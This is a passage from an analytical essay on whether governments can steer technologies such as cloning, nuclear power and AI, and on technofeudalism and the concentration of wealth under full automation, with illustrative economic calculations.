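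Karpf blames the myth of the rogue genius. The Edinburgh team needed 277 attempts to clone one sheep. Doing the same with people would have required a whole laboratory willing to deceive its ethics board and risk its members' careers, and a funder for very uncertain research, which private investors seldom support. This is a good explanation of why the bans held, but it doesn't refute Barnett and colleagues, who can point out that the benefits of cloning were slow and that only one generation has passed. The case is stronger evidence against Seed's argument, which AI companies now make about AGI. A few rich people wanted clones and several scientists said they could deliver them, but nobody did. Rogue scientists do exist, but the only one to genetically engineer humans went to prison, according to an opinion piece in The Guardian.

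Nuclear power had substitutes, as the rule requires. The research group AI Impacts dates resistance in the United States from 1964, when opponents stopped a plant at Bodega Bay in California. It dates resistance in Italy from the 1987 referendum and in Germany from the 2011 decision to close the country's reactors. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* estimates that such countries gave up between $1 billion and $10 billion in value and 1,000 to 10,000 lives each year. France kept building reactors, so these policies changed which countries had reactors and how many they had.

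Holding back nuclear power also made it more expensive. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* explains that, at first, each doubling of total nuclear capacity cut the cost of new plants by a constant fraction. If that fraction is a fifth, five doublings cut the cost by two thirds. From about 1970, opposition and regulation raised costs directly, and they also meant fewer plants were built, so builders learned less. Nuclear power now seems easy to do without partly because countries have built less of it, which has kept its cost higher.

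Human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to see whether a vaccine works, are the hardest case for determinists. AI Impacts estimates that these trials could have made covid vaccines available over a month sooner, preventing thousands of deaths and creating billions to trillions of dollars in value. Despite this quick and very large advantage, the first covid challenge trial came only after regulators had approved several vaccines by slower methods. Ethics boards take the blame if a volunteer dies and get little credit for time saved.

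Geoengineering, which would cool the planet by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere, has a similar history. AI Impacts estimates that it could bring benefits of $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year and cost a thousandth as much. Yet opposition from scientists and campaigners has blocked even small experiments.

AI Impacts acknowledges that both examples are weak because the benefits would have gone to everyone. Pfizer would have sold about as many doses either way. The rule should therefore add that a technology is hard to resist when the people deciding whether to use it can keep much of the gain.

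### Technologies that governments pushed ahead

Steering technology can also mean building the alternative early. Drago's main example is renewable energy, which governments subsidised when it couldn't yet compete with coal. Since 2010, the cost of solar power has fallen by 89 per cent, onshore wind by 71 per cent and offshore wind by 63 per cent, according to International Renewable Energy Agency (IRENA) figures reported by SolarQuarter (2026). Over 90 per cent of the large-scale renewable capacity that opened in 2025 made electricity more cheaply than the cheapest new fossil-fuel plant, according to TaiyangNews' *IRENA*.

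Renewables supply about a third of the world's electricity, not close to half, as Drago claims. The think tank Ember found that they overtook coal in 2025, with 33.8 per cent to coal's 33.0, according to TaiyangNews' *Ember*. The International Energy Agency estimates that coal was still barely ahead, with both at about 34 per cent, as Axios' *Solar power drives a renewables inflection point* (2026) reports. Much of the renewable share is hydropower, which is far older than the subsidies. Solar panels produced 2,778 of the world's 31,779 terawatt-hours, or just under 9 per cent, according to Argus Media's *Solar surge halts fossil generation rise* (2026). In 2015 they produced less than a tenth as much.

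The subsidies mainly made solar power cheap sooner. Early buyers overpaid for panels, manufacturers learned from making them, and later buyers got them cheaply. A determinist can reasonably say that solar power would have become cheap eventually without subsidies, and nobody can test that claim. But an extra twenty years of burning coal would have made a serious difference. The example applies less easily to AI because solar and coal plants both sell electricity, while an AI that helps workers and one that replaces them may not sell the same product.

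The Apollo programme was further from market demand. Drago argues that it produced technologies decades early and gave makers of integrated circuits a dependable first customer. But the Moon landings lasted only from 1969 to 1972. Governments can fund a technology long before the market would, but it stays in use only while someone is willing to keep paying for it.

| Technology | What governments and others did | What changed |
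|---|---|---|
| Printing, 15th–16th centuries | Licensing and censorship | What printers could sell openly, but not the spread of Protestantism |
| Industrial machinery, early 19th century | British export ban | At most, when other countries got it |
| Encryption, 1990s | US controls and the Clipper Chip | At most, a few years' delay |
| Nuclear weapons | Guarantees, treaties, sanctions, force | How many: nine states, against forecasts of 15 to 25 |
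| Biological weapons | Treaty ban | Probably how many, and how openly |
| Human cloning | Funding bans and ethics rules | Whether: no known case so far |
| Nuclear power | Regulation, referendums, closures | How many plants, where and at what cost |
| Solar and wind power | Subsidies | When they became cheap |
| Moon landings | Public spending | When, probably by decades |

### Why counting cases misleads

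Nobody can calculate a success rate from such a table. Once an invention has succeeded, people remember the steps that led to it and forget where its development could have stopped. Inventions that nobody built get little mention, if any. Few people have heard that the physicist Edward Teller planned a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one that destroyed Hiroshima, or that the Soviet Union cancelled an early kind of internet. Maas says that when a state drops a promising weapon out of caution, later observers tend to assume that it would never have worked.

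Suppose states seriously considered 100 weapons, built 60 and dropped 40, and that records survive of all the weapons they built but only a quarter of those they dropped. A historian would find records of 70 weapons, 60 of them built. That is 86 per cent rather than the true 60 per cent, and the historian might conclude that restraint hardly ever works.

Lists of technological restraint have the opposite fault, because they can include technologies that were poor products or were avoided through a misunderstanding. Maas has compiled a longlist of about 160 candidate cases. AI Impacts has a shorter list, but had investigated only three of its cases when it last updated the list in 2023. Its uninvestigated candidates include airships, which had practical drawbacks. Maas's examples include nuclear-powered aircraft, which were expensive as well as risky, and English mechanical sawmills, which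 investors avoided for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them. Some cases of real restraint may look more successful than they were, because a state that breaks a ban in secret leaves no record. Other cases are unfinished, such as electric cars, which had as large a share of the American market as petrol cars in the 1900s, then nearly vanished, and have since come back.

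Forecasts written down beforehand are better evidence because hindsight can't alter them. The forecasts about the bomb and cloning were confident and wrong, though people may also remember striking failures better than dull successes. The cases are more useful for working out which conditions favour restraint.

### Which past cases AI resembles

The incentives to develop AI are closer to those for industrial machinery than to those for cloning. AI brings in money quickly, and AI Impacts expects its owners to be able to keep more of the profits than the owners of nuclear power or geoengineering could. Maas observes that the technologies a single country abandoned often took a long and uncertain time to develop with nothing to sell along the way, were controlled by one institution, or faced a hostile public. These conditions are weak or missing in AI, whose developers sell each model while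 they build the next.

AI also has military value, but nuclear weapons may have been easier to give up than AI would be. Sweden lost little else by going without nuclear weapons, while a country without advanced AI would also lose its civilian benefits. An ally's promise of protection can replace a weapon but not those benefits. International rules on AI weapons are also weaker. According to Perry World House's comparison, treaties cover nuclear and biological weapons, but only a political declaration covers autonomous weapons.

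The cost and visibility of AI training give more hope for restraint. Robichaud compares computing power to enriched uranium, the scarce ingredient that inspectors can watch, and puts the cost of training a leading model in 2023 at hundreds of millions of dollars. Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute reports in *The Closing Window* (2026) that relatively few large data centres hold the vast majority of AI computing power and that a handful of factories make nearly all the advanced chips. Few researchers can push the frontier forward. So few actors can build leading models, just as few could build the bomb in the 1950s. But AI Impacts points out that a data centre training a dangerous model may look much like one updating a search engine.

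Once trained, a model is more like encryption software. Training may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips, but running the model takes only a few. The largest open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive, and no inspector can prove that a company has deleted every copy.

Training is also getting easier to hide. Peter Barnett cites estimates that better methods cut the computing power needed for a given ability by a factor of three to sixty each year. If developers used the whole saving to reduce the number of chips, a model that needs 100,000 chips to train today would need about 1,200 after four years at the slow rate, or fewer than 30 after two years at the fast rate. The similarity to nuclear weapons therefore weakens as methods improve.

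Controlling AI on the nuclear model would also have limits, even if it succeeded. The harm from reactors grows roughly with their number, but AI Impacts warns that a single powerful AI system might endanger everybody, in which case limiting the technology to nine owners would not be enough. If the danger is instead that a few owners come to dominate everyone else, non-proliferation would leave the technology with those who already have it.

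## What is technofeudalism, and is the economy already heading there?

People who fear that a few owners of AI will dominate everyone else often call that outcome technofeudalism. The word has two meanings, and writers often switch between them.

In the platform sense, technofeudalism is an economy dominated by rents paid to the owners of digital platforms, such as Amazon's website and Apple's App Store. The former Greek finance minister Varoufakis and the French economist Cédric Durand have done the most to develop this idea, and Varoufakis thinks such an economy already exists. In the ownership sense, it is a fixed hierarchy that forms after AI makes labour worthless. *Techno-Feudalism and the Rise of AGI* (2025) uses the word this way, for a society in which owning AGI determines economic power.

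The two senses of technofeudalism conflict on who produces things. In Varoufakis's account, ordinary companies and their workers still produce everything of value, and platform owners take a growing share of it. In the ownership sense, workers produce nothing that anyone needs to buy. So high app-store fees aren't evidence that labour will become worthless. In *You're not ready for how AI will refactor society*, daveshap calls technofeudalism "all but guaranteed" on the grounds that machines will outdo human intelligence, which has nothing to do with platform fees. The platform sense can be checked against today's economy, while whether inequality would become permanent once labour lost its value is a separate question about AGI.

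### Profit, rent and cloud rent

Profit and rent are both money left over after costs. Varoufakis (2024) explains in *Welcome to Technofeudalism* that competition wears away profit but not rent. Sony made large profits from the Walkman until imitators cut into them and Apple's iPod took the market. A landlord in an up-and-coming neighbourhood, however, can get richer without doing anything when the neighbours compete to improve their shops, because nobody can make more land on that street.

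Varoufakis argues that platforms have turned customers into something like land. Apple let outside developers write apps for the iPhone and took 30 per cent of their revenue. He calls such fees cloud rent. Once the developers and their customers were there, a rival could build a better phone and still fail, because few developers would write apps for it. *The Political Economy of Technofeudalism* formally defines his terms. Cloud capital is the network of machines, software and algorithms that platform owners use to change how people behave. A cloud fief is a trading platform where the owner's algorithm matches buyers with sellers. Vassal capitalists are companies that must pay to sell there.

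In *Big Tech are the new Soviets* (UnHerd, 2025), Varoufakis puts Amazon's cut of an espresso machine's price at up to 40 per cent. Suppose the machine sells for $200 and costs the manufacturer $110 to make and deliver. At 40 per cent, Amazon takes $80 and the manufacturer keeps $10. Suppose also that listing the machine and handling the payment costs Amazon $20, including a normal return on its investment. If several equally good platforms competed for the manufacturer's business, the fee would fall towards $20. The other $60 is rent, which Amazon can charge only because the manufacturer has no other good way to reach those customers. Varoufakis often treats the whole $80 as cloud rent, but by his own general definition, rent is only the payment above the minimum needed to get a thing produced.

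In WIRED's interview *Welcome to the Age of Technofeudalism* (2024), Yanis Varoufakis was asked how an app store differs from a shopping mall. He answered that a mall charges a fixed rent. If a shop pays $6,000 a month and its sales double from $20,000 to $40,000, its rent falls from 30 to 15 per cent of sales, while Apple's cut would double to $12,000. The distinction is weak because many malls also take a percentage of sales. A better one is that app sellers find it harder to move elsewhere.

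Varoufakis also thinks platforms depend on unpaid work. People who post videos or write reviews make a platform more attractive, so they add to its owner's capital without a wage. He calls them cloud serfs. In *Jacobin magazine's David Moscrop reviews my Technofeudalism*, he told Moscrop (2024) that this was his main reason for saying the system is no longer capitalism. But a serf could not leave the lord's land, and people post videos largely because they enjoy it. The Dispatch's *Servants of the Tech Moguls?*, a hostile review of his book, points out that many users would want hundreds or thousands of dollars a year to give up these services. These users get something in return, even if the owners get more.

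The size of the rents matters more than what we call the system. Varoufakis told WIRED that by his calculations cloud rent takes between 35 and 40 per cent of gross domestic product (GDP). That can't be right, because pay for work takes more than half of national income in most rich countries, so his figure would leave almost nothing for other companies' profits, landlords and lenders. Google's parent company, Alphabet, earned $41 billion in 2020, when American GDP was about $21 trillion. Thirty-five per cent of that GDP is about 180 times what Alphabet earned.

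### Durand's version

Durand (2022) makes a more careful case in *Scouting capital's frontiers*, using the historian Guy Bois's two-part definition of feudalism: small producers work individually, and lords collect a levy from them by political force. Durand accepts that the first part doesn't fit today's economy, because modern production ties everyone together more tightly than ever, but he thinks the second does. A search engine improves as more people use it, so its users gather in one place, and the owner controls how they find each other. Durand compares the owner's income to a road toll.

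Owners of software and data also gain an advantage as an industry grows. If a shoe company doubles its output, its suppliers need twice as much leather, but the owner of its ordering software spends almost nothing more. Durand argues that these owners therefore capture more and more value without organising much production themselves. He thinks they invest to extend their control and no longer mainly to make things better or more cheaply.

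His evidence is that the rest of the economy is doing badly. Fixed investment in rich OECD countries has declined as a share of GDP over half a century. Durand (2025), in *Where is Digital Technology Taking Us?*, adds that private net investment in the euro area, Britain and the United States collapsed after 2008 and never recovered, while technology companies were investing heavily. He admits that finance, inequality and government policy also affect investment. The timing is a larger problem for his argument. By his own account, productivity growth has been falling since the mid-1990s, before Google existed and more than a decade before Apple opened its App Store, so the platforms may have worsened the slowdown but can't have started it.

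### Varoufakis's argument about AI

In February 2026, Varoufakis (2026) extended his theory to AI in *Can we escape AI slavery?* He thinks selling AI subscriptions is a bubble, because developers' costs are growing exponentially while revenue grows roughly in a straight line, and because the Chinese company DeepSeek released a free service in January 2025 that he considers as good as ChatGPT. He concludes that AI companies will have to collect cloud rents or fail. Ten months after he wrote this, the subscription business had not collapsed, and Anthropic, which sells its models, was preparing to offer shares to the public. Ten months is a short test of the forecast, but the companies he expected to fail are still growing.

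The rents are supposed to come from AI assistants. An assistant that remembers everything you have said, wished for and regretted could keep you company and learn how far it can push its recommendations. Varoufakis expects people to become so dependent that switching to a rival would feel more like a divorce than like changing shops. He made similar claims about Alexa, Amazon's smart speaker, which The Dispatch calls an expensive bust that people use for songs and weather forecasts. Today's assistants are far more capable, so Alexa's failure doesn't show that he is wrong this time. But the dependence he describes comes from both affection and stored memories, and a law could require companies to hand over the memories.

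He then argues that AI will end price competition. His example is the grocery delivery company Instacart, which he says charges each customer as much as they will pay and makes prices impossible to compare.

Suppose a coffee machine costs $100 to supply and three customers would pay at most $120, $160 and $200. A shop that must set one price does best at $160, where it sells two machines and makes a profit of $120. A shop that knows each customer's limit can charge exactly that, so it sells three machines and makes $180. One more person gets a machine, but nobody pays less than their limit. If a rival openly offers the same machine for $110, however, all three customers will go there. Personalised pricing can therefore end competition only while customers can't see other offers. AI could help sellers hide those offers, but an assistant that worked for the customer could search every shop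 in seconds, so who controls the assistant matters more here than how clever it is.

In the last part of the argument, platform owners and ordinary companies behave like predators and prey. When ordinary companies are profitable, platform owners build more cloud capital to take a share. Eventually there is too much cloud capital for the profits available, and the rate of rent falls. Investment then returns to ordinary production, which pushes down the rate of profit there, and the cycle starts again. Varoufakis expects the cycle to end in collapse, because platforms rely on unpaid users and employ few people for the money they take in. As rents grow relative to wages, people have less to spend, so companies earn less and can pay less rent.

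The comparison with animals doesn't support that ending, because in the simplest mathematical model of predators and prey, both populations rise and fall forever. The collapse comes entirely from the added assumption that platform owners don't put the money back into the economy. But Meta, Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon planned to spend $320 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025, a figure Durand takes from his critic Evgeny Morozov. That money pays builders, chipmakers and electricity companies. Varoufakis could answer that data centres employ few people once they are running. A government could still tax the rents and spend the money, and Varoufakis himself expects central banks to keep printing money to fill the gap.

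If he is right about the collapse, his theory gives little support to the view that technofeudalism is humanity's permanent future. An economy that destroys its own source of income would not last, and he does not say what would replace it.

### "It could not be otherwise"

Varoufakis writes that AI's technofeudal side is winning and that "It could not be otherwise." He argues that any company that can will choose lasting rents over profits a rival might wipe out overnight. Yet he ends the same article by calling for political action. He would start by making platforms interoperable and repealing laws that strengthen Big Tech, then create a "digital monetary commons" and rethink property rights over data and cloud capital. In the WIRED interview, he also proposed taxing Amazon 5 per cent on every transaction.

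These positions are consistent if "could not be otherwise" means "could not be otherwise under the present rules". Interoperability shows how much depends on those rules. Varoufakis has more than a million followers on the social network X and would start again with about ten on its rival Bluesky, so he stays on X. If posts on Bluesky could reach his followers on X, he could leave without losing his audience, and the owner of X would lose most of the power that Varoufakis's theory attributes to cloud capital. The European Union's Digital Markets Act already includes some interoperability requirements, though Varoufakis thinks it doesn't go nearly far enough.

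He doubts that governments will act, because he thinks technology companies control them. Asked how to move forward, he said he had no idea, but that there was no alternative to politics. He may be right about the obstacles. UnHerd describes governments that keep health data and military software on computers rented from Amazon, Microsoft and Google, and a government may hesitate to punish a company whose computers it relies on. His case for inevitability is therefore a prediction that politics will fail, which is much less certain than a claim about what technology requires.

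### Is it still capitalism?

Morozov, a writer on technology and politics, argues in *Critique of Techno-Feudal Reason* that the idea of technofeudalism misunderstands what big technology companies do. In his view, Google and the music service Spotify both make a product and either sell it or give it away to sell advertising beside it. Spotify paid about $10 billion for music licences between 2006 and 2018 and lost $810 million in 2020. Google makes search results out of other people's web pages and mostly doesn't pay for them, which helps to explain why it is so profitable. Morozov also asks why a company that merely collected rent would spend so much on research. Alphabet's research spending rose from $16.6 billion in 2017 to $27.5 billion in 2020, and Amazon employed over a million people.

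Durand replies that feudal lords also spent heavily on competing with each other, by building castles and fighting wars. The comparison is fair for the size of the spending, but not for its results. While a castle does nothing for the peasant who pays for it, Google's research has produced things its customers use, including the design behind today's language models.

Morozov also objects that feudalism divided political power among many lords, whereas the American technology industry grew with the help of military spending and still works closely with the government. Durand answers that this relationship is now shifting in the companies' favour. He points to executives from Meta, Palantir and OpenAI who joined a military body while keeping their jobs, and to the Trump administration's support for stablecoins, a form of privately issued digital money. But companies and the state can grow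 more powerful together, and neither example shows that the state can no longer overrule the companies.

*Technofeudalism versus Total Capitalism*, a review in American Affairs, adds that Varoufakis and Durand confuse rent with monopoly profit. Nobody produced the land, but people did build Amazon's warehouses and software, so Amazon's earnings from them are unusually high profits rather than rent. Supermarkets have squeezed their suppliers for decades, and French farmers were protesting about it in the 1960s. Medieval peasants also had their own tools and often some common land, unlike a delivery driver who depends on an app.

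These are good reasons to reject the comparison with the Middle Ages. But platform owners may still have a new kind of power because, unlike a supermarket, they can watch each customer separately and decide which products each one sees. The label matters mainly because it affects the remedy. Competition law might be enough if platforms are ordinary monopolies, but if nobody can realistically leave them, governments might have to regulate them like water companies or own them.

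### Telling technofeudalism from monopoly

By Durand's threshold, the system has changed once owners take more through control than capitalists make by employing people. He wrote in 2022 that it was still empirically uncertain whether this had happened, partly because economists lacked the statistics to measure it. Some less ambitious measurements would still help.

| What to look at | If it is ordinary monopoly | If it is technofeudalism |
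|---|---|---|
| A rival offers something better or cheaper | Fees fall or customers leave | Fees stay high and customers stay |
| Platform rents compared with all other profits | Smaller | Larger, and still growing |
| The owners' investment | Mostly makes products better or cheaper | Mostly makes leaving harder |
| Disputes with the platform | Courts and regulators can overrule the owner | The owner's decision is final in practice |

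History offers some evidence on the first row. MySpace was the most visited website in the United States in 2006, and Facebook soon displaced it. Durand mentions this and accepts that digital markets are contestable, though he thinks the cost of data and computers now keeps small companies out. App-store commissions are better evidence for his side. Apple took 30 per cent for years, even though Google's Android phones were an obvious alternative. But Google ran a store on much the same terms, so the commission could just be the result of two companies sharing a market.

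So far, AI models look more like the Walkman than like land. Morozov points to price wars over AI services. *Separating AI's Technological Problems from Its Capitalism Problems*, which the security expert Bruce Schneier posted in August 2026, describes Chinese developers who give away efficient models, some small enough to run on a personal computer. Better methods also keep reducing the computing power needed for a given ability. Even at threefold a year, the lowest estimate Peter Barnett cites, work that needs $9 of computing today would need $1 in two years. A company that tried to charge a high rent for today's level of ability would soon face competitors who could supply it for very little. Varoufakis agrees that profits from selling models are precarious, so he expects the companies to look for rents elsewhere.

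Advanced chip factories and large data centres remain scarce, so their few owners could charge model developers and everyone else for access. Companies that already have the customers are in a strong position too. Durand quotes Koray Kavukcuoglu of Google DeepMind saying that Google can reach people on its scale because it owns everything from the infrastructure to the product. If cheap models make the AI itself nearly worthless, whoever owns the phone or the search page can choose which model people see and charge developers to be shown, just as Amazon charges the makers of espresso machines.

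The rent that data centre owners could collect depends on whether people need the best AI or only one that is good enough. A family that wants help with its taxes can use a free model on its own computer. A bank whose rivals use the strongest system available may have to buy it too, whatever the price. Falling prices therefore help the family more than the bank, and competition between companies that use AI could keep rents high even though last year's models are almost free.

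### The machine and its owner

Schneier argues that AI's technical problems and the problems of the economy around it call for separate choices. An AI assistant for doctors, for example, could give every doctor more time with each patient, or the managers of a practice could use the same software to give one doctor five times as many patients and dismiss the other four. Schneier thinks market incentives decide which happens. He also says companies have no technical need to retrain their largest models constantly or to run AI on every web search.

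Choices about technology and choices about markets affect each other, and Schneier doesn't claim otherwise. When training the strongest model requires enormous sums, only rich companies and governments can own it. If one company stopped retraining its models while the others continued, it would probably lose customers to them. Separating the two kinds of choice is still useful because it identifies what laws can change without stopping AI. Schneier would make developers pay for their energy and environmental costs, tax their profits and enforce antitrust law. He opposes pauses in research because, he argues, China's success with open models shows how hard AI is to contain.

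China also shows, like Heilbroner's example of Soviet factories, that different political systems can control the same technology differently. Durand, who rejects technological determinism, says that the Chinese Communist Party has kept control of China's technology companies while the Trump administration has been removing restrictions on American ones. This suggests that rule by platform owners is not the only possible result, but a party that controls the platforms can also use them to control the public.

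Schneier's preferred example is Apertus, a model that Swiss public institutions built with properly licensed data, on public computers that run on hydropower. It shows that an AI model doesn't have to belong to a private company. It is much less certain that people would choose it over a stronger commercial model, and few countries could copy the project quickly. A country without Switzerland's existing universities and supercomputer might have to start by renting computers from Amazon, Microsoft or Google.

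## Would full automation concentrate wealth for good?

A public model like Apertus could hold down the rents that platform owners charge, but it wouldn't restore the income of someone whose job a machine does for less. Technofeudalism in the ownership sense starts with that loss of income. Most people own little and live on their wages. If machines could do all work more cheaply than people, nearly all income would go to whoever owned the machines.

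The blogger L Rudolf L argues that capital would therefore matter more than ever after AGI. Talent is hard to buy today because gifted people are rare, difficult to recognise and often attached to their own projects, so a start-up can beat a much richer company. After AGI, anyone with enough computing power could run many copies of the best AI researcher. Ambitious outsiders would lose their main way to get ahead, and whoever was rich when machines replaced labour would keep their lead.

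In his reply, *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* (Astral Codex Ten), Scott Alexander summarises the worry that everyone would have equally good AI investment advisers, so everyone's wealth would grow at the same rate. If wealth grew a hundredfold, a family with $10,000 would have $1 million and a family with $10 million would have $1 billion, so the second would still be a thousand times richer. A little redistribution would be enough to keep anyone from going hungry in such a world, so the complaint is about rank and influence.

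Alexander doubts that the ranking would hold. Some tycoons might use artificial wombs to have thousands of children and split their fortunes among them, though he concedes that others wouldn't. He finds it more likely that voters would tax great wealth once the economy no longer depended on capitalists for growth. He also imagines a year in which investments grow a thousandfold and everyone receives a basic income of $50,000. Someone who invested half of it would end the year with $25 million, while a neighbour who spent it all would have nothing extra. So equal returns would freeze the ranking only if people also saved at the same rate.

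The economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expect neither condition to hold. Their December 2025 essay, *Capital in the 22nd Century*, is the fullest statement of the economic case. They think the richest people would save more and earn more on their savings, so inequality would keep growing without strong redistribution.

### Hammers and hands

The idea comes from the economist Thomas Piketty, who argued in 2013 that wealth tends to concentrate from one generation to the next until a war or a spendthrift heir interrupts this. Trammell and Patel think Piketty was wrong about the past, because capital and labour have been complements. A worker with two hands gets little use out of a third hammer. As owners buy more hammers, each hammer brings in less and workers earn more, so accumulation has tended to correct the inequality it creates.

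They compare capital to water in a desert. A few people who own all the oases can charge a lot for water. If they all keep digging until the desert is a swamp, they will have far more water to sell but earn less from it in total.

Economists often describe this with the following production function:

Y = (aK^r + (1 − a)L^r)^(1/r)

Here Y is output, K is capital and L is labour. The number *a* is the weight of capital in production, and *r* measures how easily capital can stand in for labour. When *r* is below zero, the two are complements, like hammers and hands. When it is between zero and one, they are substitutes. When it is exactly one, a machine replaces a worker at a fixed rate however many machines there already are. If each input earns what its last unit adds to output, the owners of capital receive this share of income:

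aK^r / (aK^r + (1 − a)L^r)

The numbers in the next example are only illustrative. Let *a* be 0.35, keep L at 1, and raise K from 1 to 10.

| | K = 1 | K = 10, complements (r = −1) | K = 10, substitutes (r = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 1.00 | 1.46 | 3.09 |
| Capital's share of income | 35% | 5% | 63% |
| Total income of capital owners | 0.35 | 0.07 | 1.94 |
| Wage | 0.65 | 1.39 | 1.14 |

When owners have ten times as many machines, they earn about a fifth of what they earned before if machines and labour are complements, and more than five times as much if they are substitutes. Wages rise in both cases, so labour's share can shrink without pay falling. Trammell and Patel accept this. They use "full automation" to mean that nothing people value needs human labour any more, and they allow that people might still work, even for high wages.

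The evidence on the past favours Trammell and Patel over Piketty. Capital's share of income in rich countries has stayed between 20 and 40 per cent, even though the stock of machines has grown enormously. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital has not been highly substitutable for labour in the United States. Piketty relied on evidence from Britain and France in the mid-twentieth century, when capital's share of income dipped even though capital was scarcer than before or since. Trammell and Patel reply that both governments were regulating capital unusually heavily at the time.

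Capital's share of income has risen lately, to as much as 44 per cent in American business outside farming, which could be an early sign of change. But Alex Imas, who directs AGI economics at Google DeepMind, told Patel in a June 2026 interview that labour's share may not have fallen at all if statisticians had not changed their accounting methods.

In the formula, advanced AI would raise *r* from below zero to above zero. Once robots can build, run and repair other robots, a new robot doesn't need another human worker, so accumulation no longer corrects itself.

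### Who owns the machines

A large capital share makes incomes unequal only if a few people own most of the capital. The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to 1, when one person has everything. Trammell and Patel put the American figure at 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own. If everyone kept their wealth in the same fund and all income came from capital, the Gini for income would rise to about 0.75. The highest national figure on record is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

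Differences in what people own make matters worse. Housing makes up about half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans, but a cheap house near Kansas City isn't useful for making robots or a luxury that the very rich would bid for. Company shares would gain much more value, and their ownership is highly concentrated. The richest 1 per cent of American households own 54 per cent of the public shares that households hold, and the poorest half own 1 per cent. The Gini coefficient for share ownership is over 0.9, and ownership of private start-ups is even more concentrated.

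### Why fortunes would pull apart

The argument so far explains why inequality would jump, but not why it would keep rising. For that to happen, the largest fortunes must also grow faster than the rest. Suppose two families start with equal fortunes. If one fortune grows by 10 per cent a year and the other by 8, the first family will be about six times as rich as the second after a century.

Rich people have historically saved more than poor people. They have also earned higher returns, because a large fund can hire better managers and enter deals that aren't offered to small savers. Piketty found that the biggest American university endowments earned the best returns between 1980 and 2010. Private companies' share of corporate capital in the United States has risen from 8 per cent in 2000 to 19 per cent. Trammell and Patel attribute this to the growing value of secret technology, because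 small investors struggle to assess it and won't pay as much for the shares as a large investor who can inspect the company.

This part of the argument has weakened since they wrote it. In the June interview, Trammell guessed that investing in the whole economy would keep getting easier, and said OpenAI and Anthropic seemed likely to go public soon. But a public listing only helps people with money to invest, and 42 per cent of Americans owned no shares in 2022.

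New fortunes have also displaced old ones, because founders and early employees own a good part of any company that grows fast. People could no longer get rich this way if the entrepreneurs were software owned by existing investors. Under full automation, young people also couldn't build wealth in the usual way, by saving from their wages. Children's wealth would depend on how much their parents had and how much of it they passed on, and a family that spent its fortune could hardly ever earn it back. Owners who foresaw this might set up trusts that prevent their heirs from spending the money, and AI could make these restrictions easier to enforce.

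Trammell and Patel also expect that, over very long periods, most wealth would end up with people who invest roughly according to the Kelly rule, a formula for how much to stake on risky investments to make a fortune grow as fast as possible in the long run. More cautious investors would fall behind, and reckless ones would go bust.

The income gap between countries would widen for similar reasons. For about 75 years the poorest countries have on average grown faster than the richest, because imported machines and methods made their underused workers much more productive. If machines needed no workers, plentiful labour would no longer attract investors, and countries' relative incomes would stay roughly in proportion to the capital they started with. A few countries could live on oil or minerals, but natural resources earn only about 5 per cent of world income, and foreigners own many of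 those in poor countries, including about half of South Africa's.

### Does accumulation ever stop?

Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, accepts that AI could make capital a much better substitute for labour and so raise capital's share of income, but objects that this share need not reach 100 per cent. Savers stop adding machines when one more would earn too little to cover the value it loses each year (depreciation) plus the return they require for not spending their money now. For labour's share to fall to zero while people still earn something from work, the return on capital has to stay above the sum of these two however much capital there is.

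In the example with *r* at 0.5, one more unit of capital earns

0.1225 + 0.2275/√K

The return on capital begins at 0.35 and falls as capital accumulates, but it never drops below 0.1225. If investors require a return of at least 0.09, accumulation never stops and labour's share of income shrinks towards zero, though wages keep rising. If they require at least 0.14, accumulation stops when K reaches 169. Labour then receives 12.5 per cent of income, and wages are 5.2 times their starting level.

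A difference of only five percentage points in the hurdle therefore leads to two very different long-run outcomes, and nobody knows what these numbers will be. The simple formula also ignores that land or energy could run short and push the return below the hurdle.

Albrecht names perfect substitution as one other route to zero, claiming it would make labour worthless whatever the amount of capital. But in the formula, when *r* equals 1, the wage stays at 0.65 forever, and labour's share shrinks only if capital keeps growing.

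The hurdle may also depend on AI itself. A graphics chip loses most of its value to newer, better chips long before it wears out. Trammell and Patel cite an estimate that such chips lose 30 per cent of their value a year, against the usual 5 to 10 per cent for capital. Albrecht calculates that if savers want a 3 per cent return on top of that, the hurdle is 33 per cent. In the example, accumulation would then stop when K reached only about 1.2, and capital's share would rise from 35 to 37 per cent.

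That result leaves out that the old chips became obsolete because the new ones do more. If progress made each unit of capital 2.7 times as productive, the return would never fall below 33 per cent and accumulation could again go on without end. The outcome depends on whether productivity or obsolescence rises faster. Buildings and power lines also age much more slowly than chips. Patel points out that renting an H100, an Nvidia chip, costs more now than it did three years ago, because better models have given it more valuable uses. This is one product at a time when computing power is scarce, but it shows that better chips don't always make older ones worthless.

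Albrecht's objection weakens the claim that labour's share will reach zero more than it weakens the fear of concentrated wealth. If everyone in the economy that stops at K = 169 earned the same wage, and capital income were divided as American wealth is now, the Gini for income would be 0.875 × 0.75, or about 0.66, which is higher than South Africa's record. Even if capital's share stopped at 70 per cent, the Gini would be 0.53 with equal wages.

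### Who would pay a tax on capital?

Trammell and Patel propose the same remedy as Piketty, a steeply progressive and internationally coordinated tax on capital. They admit that it has a serious drawback. Taxing capital discourages saving, and in an economy that grows by accumulating capital, less saving means permanently slower growth.

Owners could also move their money abroad more easily than they can today. Suppose an investor has equal sums in two countries and starts sending all new investment to the one with lower taxes. At a 5 per cent return, it would take about a decade for that country to hold twice as much of the investor's capital as the other, but at 100 per cent it would take less than a year. Robot factories could go almost anywhere because they don't depend on a skilled local workforce. A tax haven that attracted enough of them might outgrow all the countries that wanted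 to punish it. Trammell and Patel have only a "tenuous hope" that AI would help governments coordinate.

Albrecht replies that even perfect coordination wouldn't be enough, because people can avoid the tax by spending instead of saving. If savers insist on a certain return after tax, the return before tax has to rise. That happens only when there is less capital, which lowers wages.

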